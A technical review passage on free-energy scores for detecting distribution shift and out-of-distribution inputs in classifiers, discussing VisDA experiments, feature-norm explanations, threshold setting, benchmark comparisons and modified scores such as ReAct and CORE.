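Xie and colleagues plotted histograms of free energy for the source and target data in VisDA-2017, a benchmark with twelve classes of objects, after training a network with different sets of labels. The source data were 152,397 computer renderings of 3D models, and the target data were 55,388 real photographs. When the network was trained only on the labelled renderings, the renderings had lower free energies than the photographs. When it was trained with labels for all the renderings and all the photographs, the two histograms nearly coincided. Adding labels for a small random selection of photographs narrowed the gap between the histograms slightly, and adding labels for photographs chosen by the paper's method closed most of it.

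The gradient account predicts this, because the photographs become training pictures once they are labelled. The result is more telling because Xie and colleagues began with ResNets, a standard type of image network, that had already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet. The networks had seen many photographs before they saw any renderings, but the photographs still ended up with higher free energy. The gap seems to depend more on the most recent labelled training than on everything the network has seen.

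The network had trained on the source pictures in these histograms, so memorisation could also explain their lower free energy. If the network had memorised them, any new picture, rendered or photographed, would have a higher free energy.

Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used free energy to measure this effect. He recommends computing the average free energy of a fixed, representative subset of the training data every few epochs (passes through the data) and comparing it with the average for validation data, which come from the same distribution but are not used in training. Without overfitting, the two averages should be about the same. As the model starts to overfit, the validation average rises relative to the training average, and the gap measures the overfitting. The log of the partition function, log Z, cancels in this gap as long as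 both averages are computed with the same weights. Hinton warns against interpreting changes in a single average during training, because log Z also changes a lot.

Comparing source pictures used in training with held-out source pictures splits the gap between source and target into a part due to memorisation and a part due to distribution shift. Suppose the average free energy is −11.0 for training pictures, −10.5 for held-out source pictures and −8.0 for target pictures. Memorisation then accounts for 0.5 of the total gap of 3.0, and distribution shift for 2.5. A study that compares target pictures only with training pictures can't separate the two effects.

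Xie and colleagues report a control of this kind in their appendix. They split the source data at random, trained on one half, and computed free energies for both halves and the target. The histograms of the two source halves matched, but the target's again differed. Memorisation therefore can't explain much of the gap in that experiment.

The control is only a single plot, judged by eye. A random split is also a fairly easy test if the source consists of renderings, because one 3D model can yield many pictures from different angles, so the held-out half may contain near-copies of training pictures. Holding out whole 3D models would have been stricter. A network trained much longer, or on far fewer pictures, might also memorise more.

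### Different inputs can have the same free energies

Xie and colleagues also give a general argument that the gap must exist. The model's density p(x) depends on x only through F(x), so free energy can be used in place of density. They argue that if the source and target have different distributions of pictures, their distributions of free energy must differ too.

Two sets of pictures with similar free energies aren't necessarily similar themselves. Free energy reduces a whole picture to one number, and very different sets of pictures can produce the same set of numbers. The formula also contains only the model's density, not the source's or the target's. In the paper's histograms, the free energies of the renderings and photographs nearly coincided when everything was labeled, even though the images were as different as before.

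Free energy can completely fail to reveal a shift, even in a tiny model. Suppose the source has two tight clusters of points, one for each class, around (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and a linear classifier with logits x₁ and −x₁ separates them. Rotating the plane by 180 degrees gives the target. The clusters move to (−2, −1) and (2, −1), where there were no source points, and accuracy falls from about 100% to 0%. But rotating a point only swaps its two logits, so its free energy doesn't change, and the free energy histograms for source and target are identical.

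Xie and colleagues ran a similar toy experiment, with two Gaussian clusters as the source and a rotated copy as the target. Their target did have considerably higher free energy. They observe that free energy is highest along the decision boundary, and their rotation evidently moved many points towards it. In a two-class linear model with a mean logit of zero, free energy depends only on the difference between the two logits, so it ranks inputs exactly as softmax confidence does. It therefore measures how near an input is to the boundary, which may or may not correlate with how unfamiliar the input is.

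If source and target data have the same distribution, their free energies do too. A clear difference between the free energies of held-out source data and new data is therefore evidence of a shift, but the distribution may have shifted even if the free energies match.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) puts a bound on how large the difference can be. Changing the logits by some distance changes free energy by at most the same distance, because the slopes of F are the class probabilities, and a list of probabilities is never longer than 1 as a vector. The proof splits the features into a dominant subspace, to which the classifier's last layer responds strongly, and all the remaining directions. If source and OOD features match to within ε in the dominant subspace, the average gap between the two distributions of free energy is at most:

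‖W‖ ε + ητ

‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch a feature vector, η is here the largest factor for the remaining directions, and τ limits how far the features differ in those directions. With ‖W‖ = 1, ε = 0.2, η = 0.01 and τ = 10, the features can be 10 units apart while the average free energies differ by at most 0.3. If a network has learned to ignore whatever distinguishes the target from the source, its average free energy will be almost the same on both.

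### Feature size

Many researchers explain the gap through the length, or norm, of the feature vector that enters the last layer. If that layer has no constant terms, doubling the features doubles every logit. For example, doubling logits of (2, 0, −2) to (4, 0, −4) lowers the free energy from −2.14 to −4.02. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, when the largest logit is positive, the ratio of that logit to the negative free energy never decreases as the features grow, and approaches 100%. In the example, it rises from 93% to 99.5%. For large features, free energy is therefore close to the negative of the largest logit, which is proportional to the feature norm.

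*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) tracks feature norms during training on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes, with the other four treated as unknown. The norms were similar for known and unknown classes at the start of training, then grew for both, but substantially more for the known classes. All measurements used test images, so memorisation of individual training images does not explain the difference.

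The paper bases its explanation on the two terms of the loss. When the network already classifies a picture correctly, longer features raise the correct logit and reduce the loss. When it is wrong or unsure, longer features also strengthen the wrong logits, and shortening them is one way to limit the loss. Training therefore produces long features for clear cases and short ones for doubtful cases, and pictures of new classes tend to resemble the doubtful cases. The feature norm alone separated known from unknown classes very well.

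If this is right, better classifiers should show a larger gap. The same paper tested this on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with the largest logit as the score. A basic training recipe gave 64.3% accuracy on known classes and an AUROC of 69.6% for telling known classes from unknown ones. With longer training, stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and an ensemble of five networks, among other changes, accuracy rose to 85.3% and AUROC to 84.0%. The result fits the explanation, though the changes also improved the features in other ways.

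To explain why new classes have shorter feature vectors, *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that logit-based scores mostly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class activated an average of about ten features above a threshold of 1, while an image from a new class activated about six.

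To find out which features were missing, they trained a classifier on eight classes of objects, including dogs, boats and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the object in each known-class picture and left the background sharp. If a feature's activity dropped, it had been responding to the object. They then took the new-class picture with the smallest top logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its usual contribution. The total shortfall was about 7.5, of which 6.2 came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. This was a single extreme picture, but across all 857 new-class pictures, features of this type accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

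The experiment measured the largest logit, which free energy follows closely when one class dominates. On this account, an object that activates enough familiar features gets a low free energy, however strange it is. *COSTARR* (2025) adds that training gives each class many small weights, which damp features that matter only to other classes. So anything unusual in those features has little effect on the logit of the predicted class, although it remains in the features before the last layer.

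Researchers disagree about how general the difference in norms is. *DAVIS* (2026) assumes as its starting point that well-trained classifiers consistently produce larger features for source images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) treats this as known, but points out that unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that fool a network, can also activate the features strongly. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, reject it as a general rule. Across a range of ImageNet classifiers, they found that natural OOD images tended to have even larger features than ImageNet images, although noise and single-colour images had small features in most of the models. They remark that the earlier evidence for small OOD features came mostly from simple, heavily over-trained networks.

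The measurements by Müller and Hein seem to me the best evidence on this question, because they cover large modern networks.

Free energy can still be lower on source data in networks that produce longer features for OOD data, because a logit depends on the direction of the features as well as their length. With class weights of length 1, a source picture whose features have length 10 and a cosine of 0.8 with the weights gets a logit of 8, while an OOD picture with features of length 12 and a cosine of 0.5 gets a logit of 6. In these networks, any such gap must come from the direction of the features.

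### Changes of style and changes in the mix of classes

The evidence on feature size comes from new classes, and covariate shift, as in VisDA, may work differently. *NEO* (2025) compared the features of clean pictures with those of artificially corrupted copies and recorded which of the 768 features changed most in each picture. For changes of contrast, fewer than 20 features accounted for 95% of the pictures. Across all the corruptions, fewer than 50 accounted for 80%. According to the paper, this suggests that a corruption may shift the features of all pictures in roughly the same direction, whatever their class.

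If a corruption shifts the features of every picture by the same vector, it adds a fixed amount to each class's logit. When the classes' weight vectors sum to zero, as weight decay encourages, these amounts also sum to zero, so some logits rise while others fall. The corruption could then raise the free energy of dog pictures and lower that of cat pictures, and the average over all pictures might hide both changes.

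A difference in class proportions can make average free energy higher on the target than on the source, even if every target picture looks just like the training data. *TriScore* reports that trained networks give some classes persistently larger logits than others. Suppose cats have an average free energy of −10 and dogs −8. A source with equal numbers of each averages −9, while a target with nine dogs to every cat averages −8.2. Comparing free energies within each class, or reweighting the target to the source's class proportions, would remove this effect, but both require labels for the target.

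## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a threshold on free energy

If source inputs tend to have lower free energy than other inputs, a detector can flag inputs whose free energy is above a chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2020 for trained classifiers. The post-hoc score leaves the network's weights and predictions unchanged and requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Later tests found that it works well on some networks and no better than guessing on others.

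### Setting the threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take source inputs that the network did not train on, and compute the free energy of each at T = 1.
2. Sort the values and choose the threshold that 95% of them don't exceed. With 1,000 held-out images, this is the 950th lowest value.
3. Compute the free energy of each new input.
4. Accept the input and use the network's prediction if its free energy is at or below the threshold. Otherwise flag the input as unfamiliar.

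Liu and colleagues only require the threshold to accept a large share of source inputs. The 95% figure comes from the usual measure, FPR95, and a user can choose a different percentage.

The first step should use held-out inputs because a threshold set on memorised training images would be too low and would reject more than 5% of new source images. With 1,000 held-out images, the true acceptance rate is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%, but with 100 it can easily be 4 points off. The threshold has to be set again after any further training.

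### The results of 2020

Liu and colleagues trained one WideResNet, a ResNet variant with wider layers, on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100. They tested each on six sets of OOD images: surface textures, house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365), LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent for maximum softmax probability and for free energy.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, free energy | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, free energy |
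|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3 | 52.8 | 83.3 | 79.4 |
| SVHN | 48.5 | 35.6 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Places365 | 59.5 | 40.1 | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.8 | 8.3 | 66.5 | 35.3 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.2 | 27.6 | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| iSUN | 56.0 | 33.7 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Average | 51.0 | 33.0 | 80.4 | 73.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the average fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, and free energy did better on all six sets. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, but most of that gain came from LSUN-Crop, and the average improvement on the other five sets was only 1.9 points. Free energy did slightly worse on house numbers. The benefit was clearer for a third network, with house numbers as the source, at 13.83% compared with 22.52%.

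The gains in AUROC were smaller. The CIFAR-10 average rose from 90.90% with softmax confidence to 91.88% with free energy, but softmax confidence scored higher on two of the six sets, with 91.89% against 90.96% on house numbers and 88.50% against 85.22% on textures. The difference on textures is too large to come only from thresholds that accept more than 95% of source images, so free energy must accept more textures than softmax confidence at some stricter thresholds, even though it accepts fewer at 95%.

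Liu and colleagues also compared free energy with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, scaled by the features' spread. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance had a much better average FPR95 than free energy (54.04% against 73.60%). On CIFAR-10, free energy had the better average FPR95 (33.01% against 37.08%), but Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC. The performance of Mahalanobis distance also varied widely between test sets. With the CIFAR-100 network, it wrongly accepted 21% of LSUN-Resize images but 91% of LSUN-Crop images, and free energy did far better on LSUN-Crop.

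Liu and colleagues defend free energy by pointing out that it has no settings to tune, whereas Mahalanobis distance has several and sometimes needs extra data to choose them. This is an advantage for someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but it matters less when a few examples of such inputs are available.

They found that temperatures above 1 make detection worse, but they tested this only on the CIFAR-10 network and tried no temperatures below 1. So T = 1 is a sensible default, but not necessarily the best value. Testing lower temperatures would also have shown whether summing over classes improves detection over using the largest logit alone.

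### What the error rate means in use

Suppose a detector with the CIFAR-10 network's 33% FPR95 receives 990 inputs from the source and 10 OOD inputs. It flags 5% of the source inputs, about 50, and 67% of the OOD inputs, about 7. Only about 12% of the flagged inputs are therefore OOD.

Softmax confidence, with an FPR95 of 51%, would find about 5 of the 10 OOD inputs with the same 50 false alarms. The 18-point improvement in FPR95 therefore means finding about two more OOD inputs per thousand inputs. At the CIFAR-100 rate of 73.6%, free energy would find fewer than 3 of the 10.

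With a 33% FPR95, about 7% of all inputs must be OOD for half of the flagged inputs to be OOD. Accepting 99% of source inputs instead of 95% cuts the false alarms from about 50 to 10 per thousand source inputs, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs, and we can't tell from the FPR95 how many more. Whether 50 false alarms per thousand are tolerable depends on what follows a flag. For some tasks a person can easily take a second look, but false alarms are harder to tolerate when each one triggers an emergency stop of a vehicle.

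### Rankings across architectures

Researchers now mostly treat plain free energy as a baseline for new methods. *TriScore*, for example, includes it among 15 existing detectors for comparison. Free energy's rank in such comparisons varies greatly with the network.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional image network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and which they fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. They sorted the OOD data into near, middle and far by distances in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. For each setting, they then identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

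On VGG-13, free energy and the largest logit were most consistently in the leading group for near-OOD data. Free energy remained in that group for mid-range OOD data, but scores computed from the features led on far-OOD data. On the fine-tuned transformers, free energy never reached the leading group, even after a filtering step slightly improved it. Scores that measure how poorly a simple model of the source features reconstructs an input did better.

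Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier present this as correlated with the geometry of the features. The class averages of the features align closely with the weights of the last layer in VGG-13 but not in the transformers. VGG-13 and the transformers also differ in architecture and pre-training, so comparing them can't show which of these put free energy at a disadvantage.

In smaller comparisons, too, no simple score performs best in every case. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, softmax confidence had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d. Free energy had the lowest on MobileNetV3, a compact network, where softmax confidence did much worse. On the Swin Transformer, the largest logit had the lowest FPR95 and free energy the second lowest.

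The gap in difficulty between near-OOD and far-OOD data also varies. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) computed free energy from the logits of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured an average AUROC of 87.6% on near-OOD data and 91.2% on far-OOD data. They then applied the same formula to the outputs of each hidden layer. Choosing the best layer in hindsight raised the figures to 90.3% and 96.0%.

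That isn't yet a usable detector, because the best layer depends on the OOD data, and in some layers OOD images had lower values than source images. When Guglielmo and Masana combined all the layers without knowing which would work best, the result was worse than plain free energy. Still, hidden layers evidently contain information about unfamiliarity that the logits lack. Several hidden layers beat the logits on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 images, which are a covariate shift, and early layers looked promising.

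### The effect of training

Comparisons between architectures usually change several things at once. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture and training data fixed in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tested 21 detectors, including free energy, on eight out-of-distribution datasets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes.

The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either alone. A detector that performs well on the standard ResNet-50 may therefore be mediocre on a ResNet-50 trained with a different recipe.

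More accurate classifiers weren't reliably better at detection either. Averaged over all the detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Many of the more accurate networks were trained on altered images, for example with MixUp, which blends two images and their labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation narrows the range of the largest logits, so the values for source and OOD images overlap more. Free energy stays close to minus the largest logit, so it should also separate them less well. These results also limit the earlier finding that improving a classifier's accuracy on TinyImageNet made new classes easier to detect.

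They also separated source images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 90.7% when distinguishing OOD images from correctly classified ones, but only 67.7% when distinguishing them from misclassified ones. A score based on the distance to the nearest training features dropped much less, from 89.1% to 84.0%. Krumpl and colleagues report the largest drops for scores that depend only on the network's output. Many of the false alarms from such scores are therefore ordinary source images that the network misclassifies. Rejecting them may be useful because the predictions are wrong, but it doesn't detect a shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD images only with correctly classified source images, which probably made free energy look better than it would have with all source images included.

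SCALE, which rescales the features and usually then applies free energy, had the best average rank. It achieved its best or nearly its best results with the standard recipe, which suggests that its design suits that recipe in particular. The comparison also included some OOD images for tuning the detectors with adjustable settings, which plain free energy can't benefit from.

### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

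Most of these tests use general collections of photographs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested free energy on a narrower task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on about 8,500 leaf images. The OOD images showed cars, textures and flowers. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in per cent.

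| Score | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 94.2 | 41.5 / 100.0 |
| Free energy, post-hoc | 51.6 / 99.5 | 77.7 / 95.6 | 40.4 / 99.6 |
| Free energy after fine-tuning | 93.8 / 30.6 | 94.2 / 23.1 | 95.2 / 21.2 |

The paper calls the post-hoc score a "meaningful improvement" over softmax confidence, but its figures barely support that. Plain free energy was slightly better on cars, nearly equal on textures and slightly worse on flowers, where both scores ranked flowers as more familiar than apple leaves. A threshold that accepted 95% of the leaves also accepted nearly every car.

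The paper gives two different values for the softmax AUROC on flowers, 41.5% in the table and 58% in the text. They add up to almost 100%, as they would if someone had reversed the sign of the score in one place. Both values are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The problem was at least partly in the logits. The same network separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81% when the score was the distance from each picture's features to those of the five nearest training images. Replacing the softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs also helped, giving AUROCs of 75% on cars, 84% on textures and 79% on flowers without any OOD data in training.

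Fine-tuning made by far the largest difference to free energy. It used 1,600 unrelated ImageNet-style pictures as examples of unfamiliar inputs and trained the network to keep their free energy above one margin and that of leaves below another. Accuracy, averaged over the five classes, fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. The good results in the last row of the table come from the fine-tuned network, so they don't show how well the post-hoc score works.

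### Text classifiers

Chen, Bi and colleagues tested free energy on text in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters, on four tasks: two classifying reviews as positive or negative (SST-2 and IMDB), one classifying questions by type, and one classifying newsgroup posts by topic. They used texts from other tasks and several further collections as OOD data.

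Free energy had an average FPR95 of 37.1%, compared with 41.6% for softmax confidence and 17.4% for Mahalanobis distance. It improved on softmax confidence only for questions and newsgroup topics. On newsgroup topics the rate fell from 50.0% to 32.3%, but on the two review tasks it was slightly higher.

The number of classes may explain the split. The review tasks have only two classes, and in that case both scores rank inputs identically if each input's logits average zero. Logits in real networks meet this condition only approximately, which is consistent with the small differences.

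Mahalanobis distance outperformed free energy on all four tasks. When Chen and colleagues measured it on features averaged over all the words and layers, its average FPR95 fell to 3.1%. As in the leaf study, the logits had lost much of the features' information about whether an input was unfamiliar.

These are small classifiers by current standards, each with a short list of labels. A generative language model computes logits over its whole vocabulary at every position in a text, so it has a free energy for each position rather than a single one for the text. Results on text classifiers therefore don't directly apply to it.

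### Detecting a shift in a whole batch

A detector that works poorly on single inputs can still work well for detecting a shift across many inputs. Suppose source and target free energies are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the target mean is half a standard deviation higher. A random target input then has a higher free energy than a random source input about 64% of the time, not much better than guessing. A threshold that accepts 95% of source inputs would also accept 87% of target inputs.

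We can also compare the average free energy of 100 source inputs with that of 100 target inputs. Each average has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so their difference has a standard error of about 0.14. The expected gap of 0.5 is therefore about 3.5 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about 94% of the time, although it couldn't identify which inputs were unusual.

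The calculation assumes that every input in the second batch comes from the target. If only one in ten does, the gap between the averages shrinks to 0.05 standard deviations, and the same certainty requires about 10,000 inputs on each side. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. A hundred consecutive frames of a video may contain little more information than one frame, so the true standard error would be much larger than the formula gives. A change in the mix of classes can also trigger the test.

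Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared methods for detecting shifts in whole datasets, varying the size of the shift and the fraction of the data affected. The most successful method used a pre-trained classifier to reduce each input to fewer numbers, then applied a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of values plausibly come from the same distribution.

This supports testing batches through a classifier, but not using free energy in particular. A test on free energy can miss changes that are obvious in the classifier's full output. For example, if cats and dogs have the same range of free energies, a batch containing only cats passes the test, even though its average softmax probabilities would clearly show the change.

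### Estimating accuracy without labels

Detecting a shift doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier loses on the new data. The loss could be 2 points or 40, and measuring it requires labels. In *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) use free energy to estimate the accuracy without labels.

To estimate a network's accuracy on unlabelled target data, researchers make many altered copies of labelled source data, for example by adding artificial fog of increasing thickness. They compute the network's accuracy and average free energy on each copy. As the fog thickens, accuracy falls and average free energy rises. They fit a straight line to these pairs, compute the average free energy of the target data and read the predicted accuracy off the line. If copies with an average free energy of −10 had an accuracy of 90% and copies averaging −7 had 60%, a target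 averaging −8.5 would get an estimate of 75%.

On artificially altered images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a line fitted to average free energy explained about 96% of the variance in accuracy. Average softmax confidence explained 95% on CIFAR-10, and *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) reports similarly high figures on that dataset for several scores unrelated to free energy. A high correlation on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence for any particular score. The difference was larger on TinyImageNet, where confidence explained only 77%.

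Natural shifts are a harder test, because the line is fitted to artificial ones. On separately collected images of the same classes, Peng and colleagues found that accuracy estimates from average free energy were off by an average of 2.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for TinyImageNet, compared with 8.6 and 10.9 for average confidence. The error reached 5.9 points on STL-10, one of the sets used for CIFAR-10, and 8.5 on images taken from video. For text classifiers judging whether one sentence follows from another, the error averaged 7.2 points and was 10.5 on a deliberately difficult collection. An estimate that is off by 3 points would be good enough to decide whether a model needs retraining, but one that is off by 10 often wouldn't be.

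Peng and colleagues prefer a modified measure, meta-distribution energy (MDE), which reduced the average errors to 1.8 points for CIFAR-10, 2.2 for TinyImageNet and 5.8 for text. For a set of N inputs it is:

MDE = log Σ exp(F(xᵢ)) − average of F(xᵢ), where the sum runs over all N inputs

MDE depends on how widely a set's free energies are spread, not on their average, although it has been described as a smoother version of that average. Adding the same number to every free energy leaves MDE unchanged. For example, three inputs with free energies of −10, −8 and −6 have an MDE of 2.14, and so do three with −5, −3 and −1, although the averages are −8 and −3. For a large set of N inputs with normally distributed free energies, MDE is approximately log N plus half their variance. MDE therefore doesn't show whether free energies are higher on the target data than on the source data.

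The success of MDE therefore does not support the usual account that unfamiliar data have higher free energy overall. MDE may work because a shift makes some images hard to recognise while leaving others easy, which widens the spread of free energies. Because MDE includes a log N term, duplicating every image in a set raises it by 0.69, so values are comparable only between sets of equal size or after subtracting log N. Peng and colleagues give a theorem relating MDE to the classification loss, but it assumes a temperature close to zero, whereas T = 1 worked best in their experiments.

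MDE assumes that the target data contains only classes the network was trained on, in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. In a test on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its estimates remained reliable as long as the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one. They became much worse when the rarest class had 20% or less.

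## Inputs that free energy misjudges, and changes to the score

Free energy is computed from the classifier's logits alone, so a difference between two pictures that doesn't change the logits can't affect it. Some unfamiliar pictures also produce logits as high as those of source pictures. Researchers have proposed changes to the score or the network to address both problems.

### Features that the last layer discards

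In most image classifiers, the logits are Wh + b, where h is the vector of features, W is the last layer's table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. Suppose n is a vector for which Wn = 0. Then:

W(h + n) + b = Wh + b

If Wn = 0, the features h and h + n have the same logits and therefore the same free energy, however long n is. The vectors n that satisfy this equation form the null space of W. With 512 features and 10 classes, W has at most 10 independent rows, so its null space has at least 502 dimensions.

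Every score computed from logits, including softmax confidence and the largest logit, has this weakness to the same degree, although *FEVER-OOD* presents it as a weakness of free energy. The algebra shows only that such features are possible. Experiments have to show whether real unfamiliar pictures differ from source pictures mainly in these directions.

Directions outside the null space can cause nearly the same problem. W stretches any vector δ perpendicular to the null space by a factor of at least σ_min, its smallest singular value, so the logits change by at least σ_min‖δ‖. When σ_min is small, even a long step in some directions barely changes free energy, as the bound in *Beyond the Class Subspace* also implies.

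*FEVER-OOD* makes two changes to training. An extra linear layer reduces the features to a smaller number before they reach W, and a penalty proportional to 1/σ_min discourages a small σ_min. The paper tests both on methods that already train a network to separate source data from artificial outliers by free energy. One of them, VOS, creates its outliers among the features. These are its average results on CIFAR-10, where the original network has 128 features:

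| Version of VOS | FPR95, % |
|---|---|
| Original, 128 features | 33.3 |
| 96 features | 29.9 |
| 32 features | 35.7 |
| 10 features | 37.2 |
| 128 features, with penalty | 29.2 |
| 96 features, with penalty | 25.5 |

With 10 features and 10 classes, W is square and its null space can disappear, yet this version did worse than the original. Its accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 89.6%, so the narrow layer probably lost useful information too. The penalty helped without shrinking the null space. These results suggest that the null space was not the main cause of the errors. They come from one random seed and, for the penalty, from the best of several weights, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

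The extra layer can't remove the null space of the original features, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. That single layer still has at most 10 independent rows, so at least 118 of the 128 original dimensions still have no effect on the logits. Any benefit must come from how the extra layer changes training. In another test, the Dream-OOD method used generated pictures as outliers for a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Reducing the network's features from 512 to 100 lowered the FPR95 from 40.0% to 35.6%.

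A larger σ_min guarantees a difference only in the logits, although *FEVER-OOD* claims that it guarantees a detectable difference in free energy. For example, the logits (5, 0) and (0, 5) are far apart but have the same free energy, −5.007. The penalty may work because it forces the average logit to vary between pictures, which gives a method that trains free energy directly another quantity to adjust. It has this effect because σ_min is zero when the weights for each feature sum to zero over the classes, as weight decay encourages.

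### Very large logits

If features h move a distance t in direction v, the logit of class k changes by t times the dot product of v with that class's weights. If the dot product is positive for even one class, that logit grows without limit as t increases. Free energy is never higher than minus the largest logit, so it falls without limit. An input whose features lie far enough along v is therefore classified as familiar, whatever the threshold.

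The two-class model with logits x₁ and −x₁ shows this. Source points with x₁ = 2 or −2 have a free energy of −2.02, while a point with x₁ = 50, far from all of them, has a free energy of −50 and so ranks as more familiar than every source point. Softmax confidence fails here too, but it can't exceed 100%, so at worst the distant point ties with the most confident source points.

When features move away from the source in a straight line, let v be the direction of movement. If the class weights sum to zero, their dot products with v also sum to zero, so either all of them are zero, in which case v is in the null space, or at least one is positive. In the first case free energy does not change, and in the second it eventually falls without limit. Moving farther in a fixed direction therefore cannot keep making an input look less familiar.

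Pixel values have upper and lower limits, so a real picture can't produce infinite logits, but it may produce logits large enough to make its free energy misleading. This is a practical concern because Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images often have larger features than ImageNet images. Many vision transformers limit the problem by applying layer normalisation just before the last layer, which puts a fixed bound on the length of the feature vector and therefore on the logits.

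From 2021, several methods changed the activations (the values of the features) or the last layer's weights before computing free energy. ReAct caps every activation at a limit c. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 for each of three features. A source picture with activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 gets a logit of 2.7, and an unfamiliar one with 0.1, 6.0 and 0.2 gets 6.3. Capping activations at 1 reduces the second logit to 1.3 and leaves the first at 2.7.

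ReAct caps each activation at c. If activations are never negative, this also limits the logits, because no logit can exceed its constant term plus c times the sum of its positive weights. DICE keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most to the logits on source data. ASH sets activations below a chosen percentile to zero, and SCALE multiplies the activations by an exponential factor that varies between images. DICE, ASH and SCALE can reduce noise, but they don't cap the logits.

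*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared ReAct, ASH and SCALE with plain free energy on five networks. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, over eight sets of OOD images.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Swin Transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
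| ReAct | 80.4 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 |

On ResNet-50, ReAct also cut the FPR95 from 67.7% to 49.9%. On the vision transformer, ASH was worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues explain that ASH relies on only a few features being active at once, whereas layer normalisation in transformers spreads activity more evenly.

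ReAct doesn't help on every convolutional network either. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Its average FPR95 was 51.1%, compared with 48.3% for plain free energy. ReAct did better on scenes (44.2% against 54.9%) but much worse on house numbers (50.2% against 35.2%). Clipping and rescaling activations have worked best on ImageNet ResNets, so both need to be tested again on other types of network. SCALE's good average rank across the 56 ResNet-50 networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested fits this pattern.

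### Unfamiliar pictures with confident logits

An unfamiliar picture can also have logits of ordinary size for a known class because it contains the features that the network uses to recognise that class. Clipping large activations helps little in this case. Yang and colleagues proposed the CORE score for such pictures. It adds a comparison with the source pictures of the predicted class.

If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, one can split the features into a part along w and a residual perpendicular to it:

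h∥ = (h·w/‖w‖²) w, and h⊥ = h − h∥

Only h∥ affects the logit of the predicted class. Before scoring new pictures, CORE averages the residuals of labelled source pictures in each class and records the direction of each average. A new picture's membership score is the cosine between its residual and the recorded direction for its predicted class. CORE standardises this cosine and the negative free energy, using each one's mean and standard deviation on source data, and adds the two standardised values.

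For example, let w be (1, 0, 0) and let the class's residuals point towards (0, 1, 0). A source picture with features (8, 3, 0) and an unfamiliar one with features (8, 0, 3) both get a logit of 8 for this class. Their cosines are 1 and 0, so the membership score separates them.

CORE's average AUROC was 4.7 to 6.7 points higher than plain free energy's on the three ImageNet networks, with only about 13 labelled pictures per class used for calibration. The gains were 1.8 and 3.6 points on the two CIFAR-100 networks. The membership score alone also beat free energy on ImageNet.

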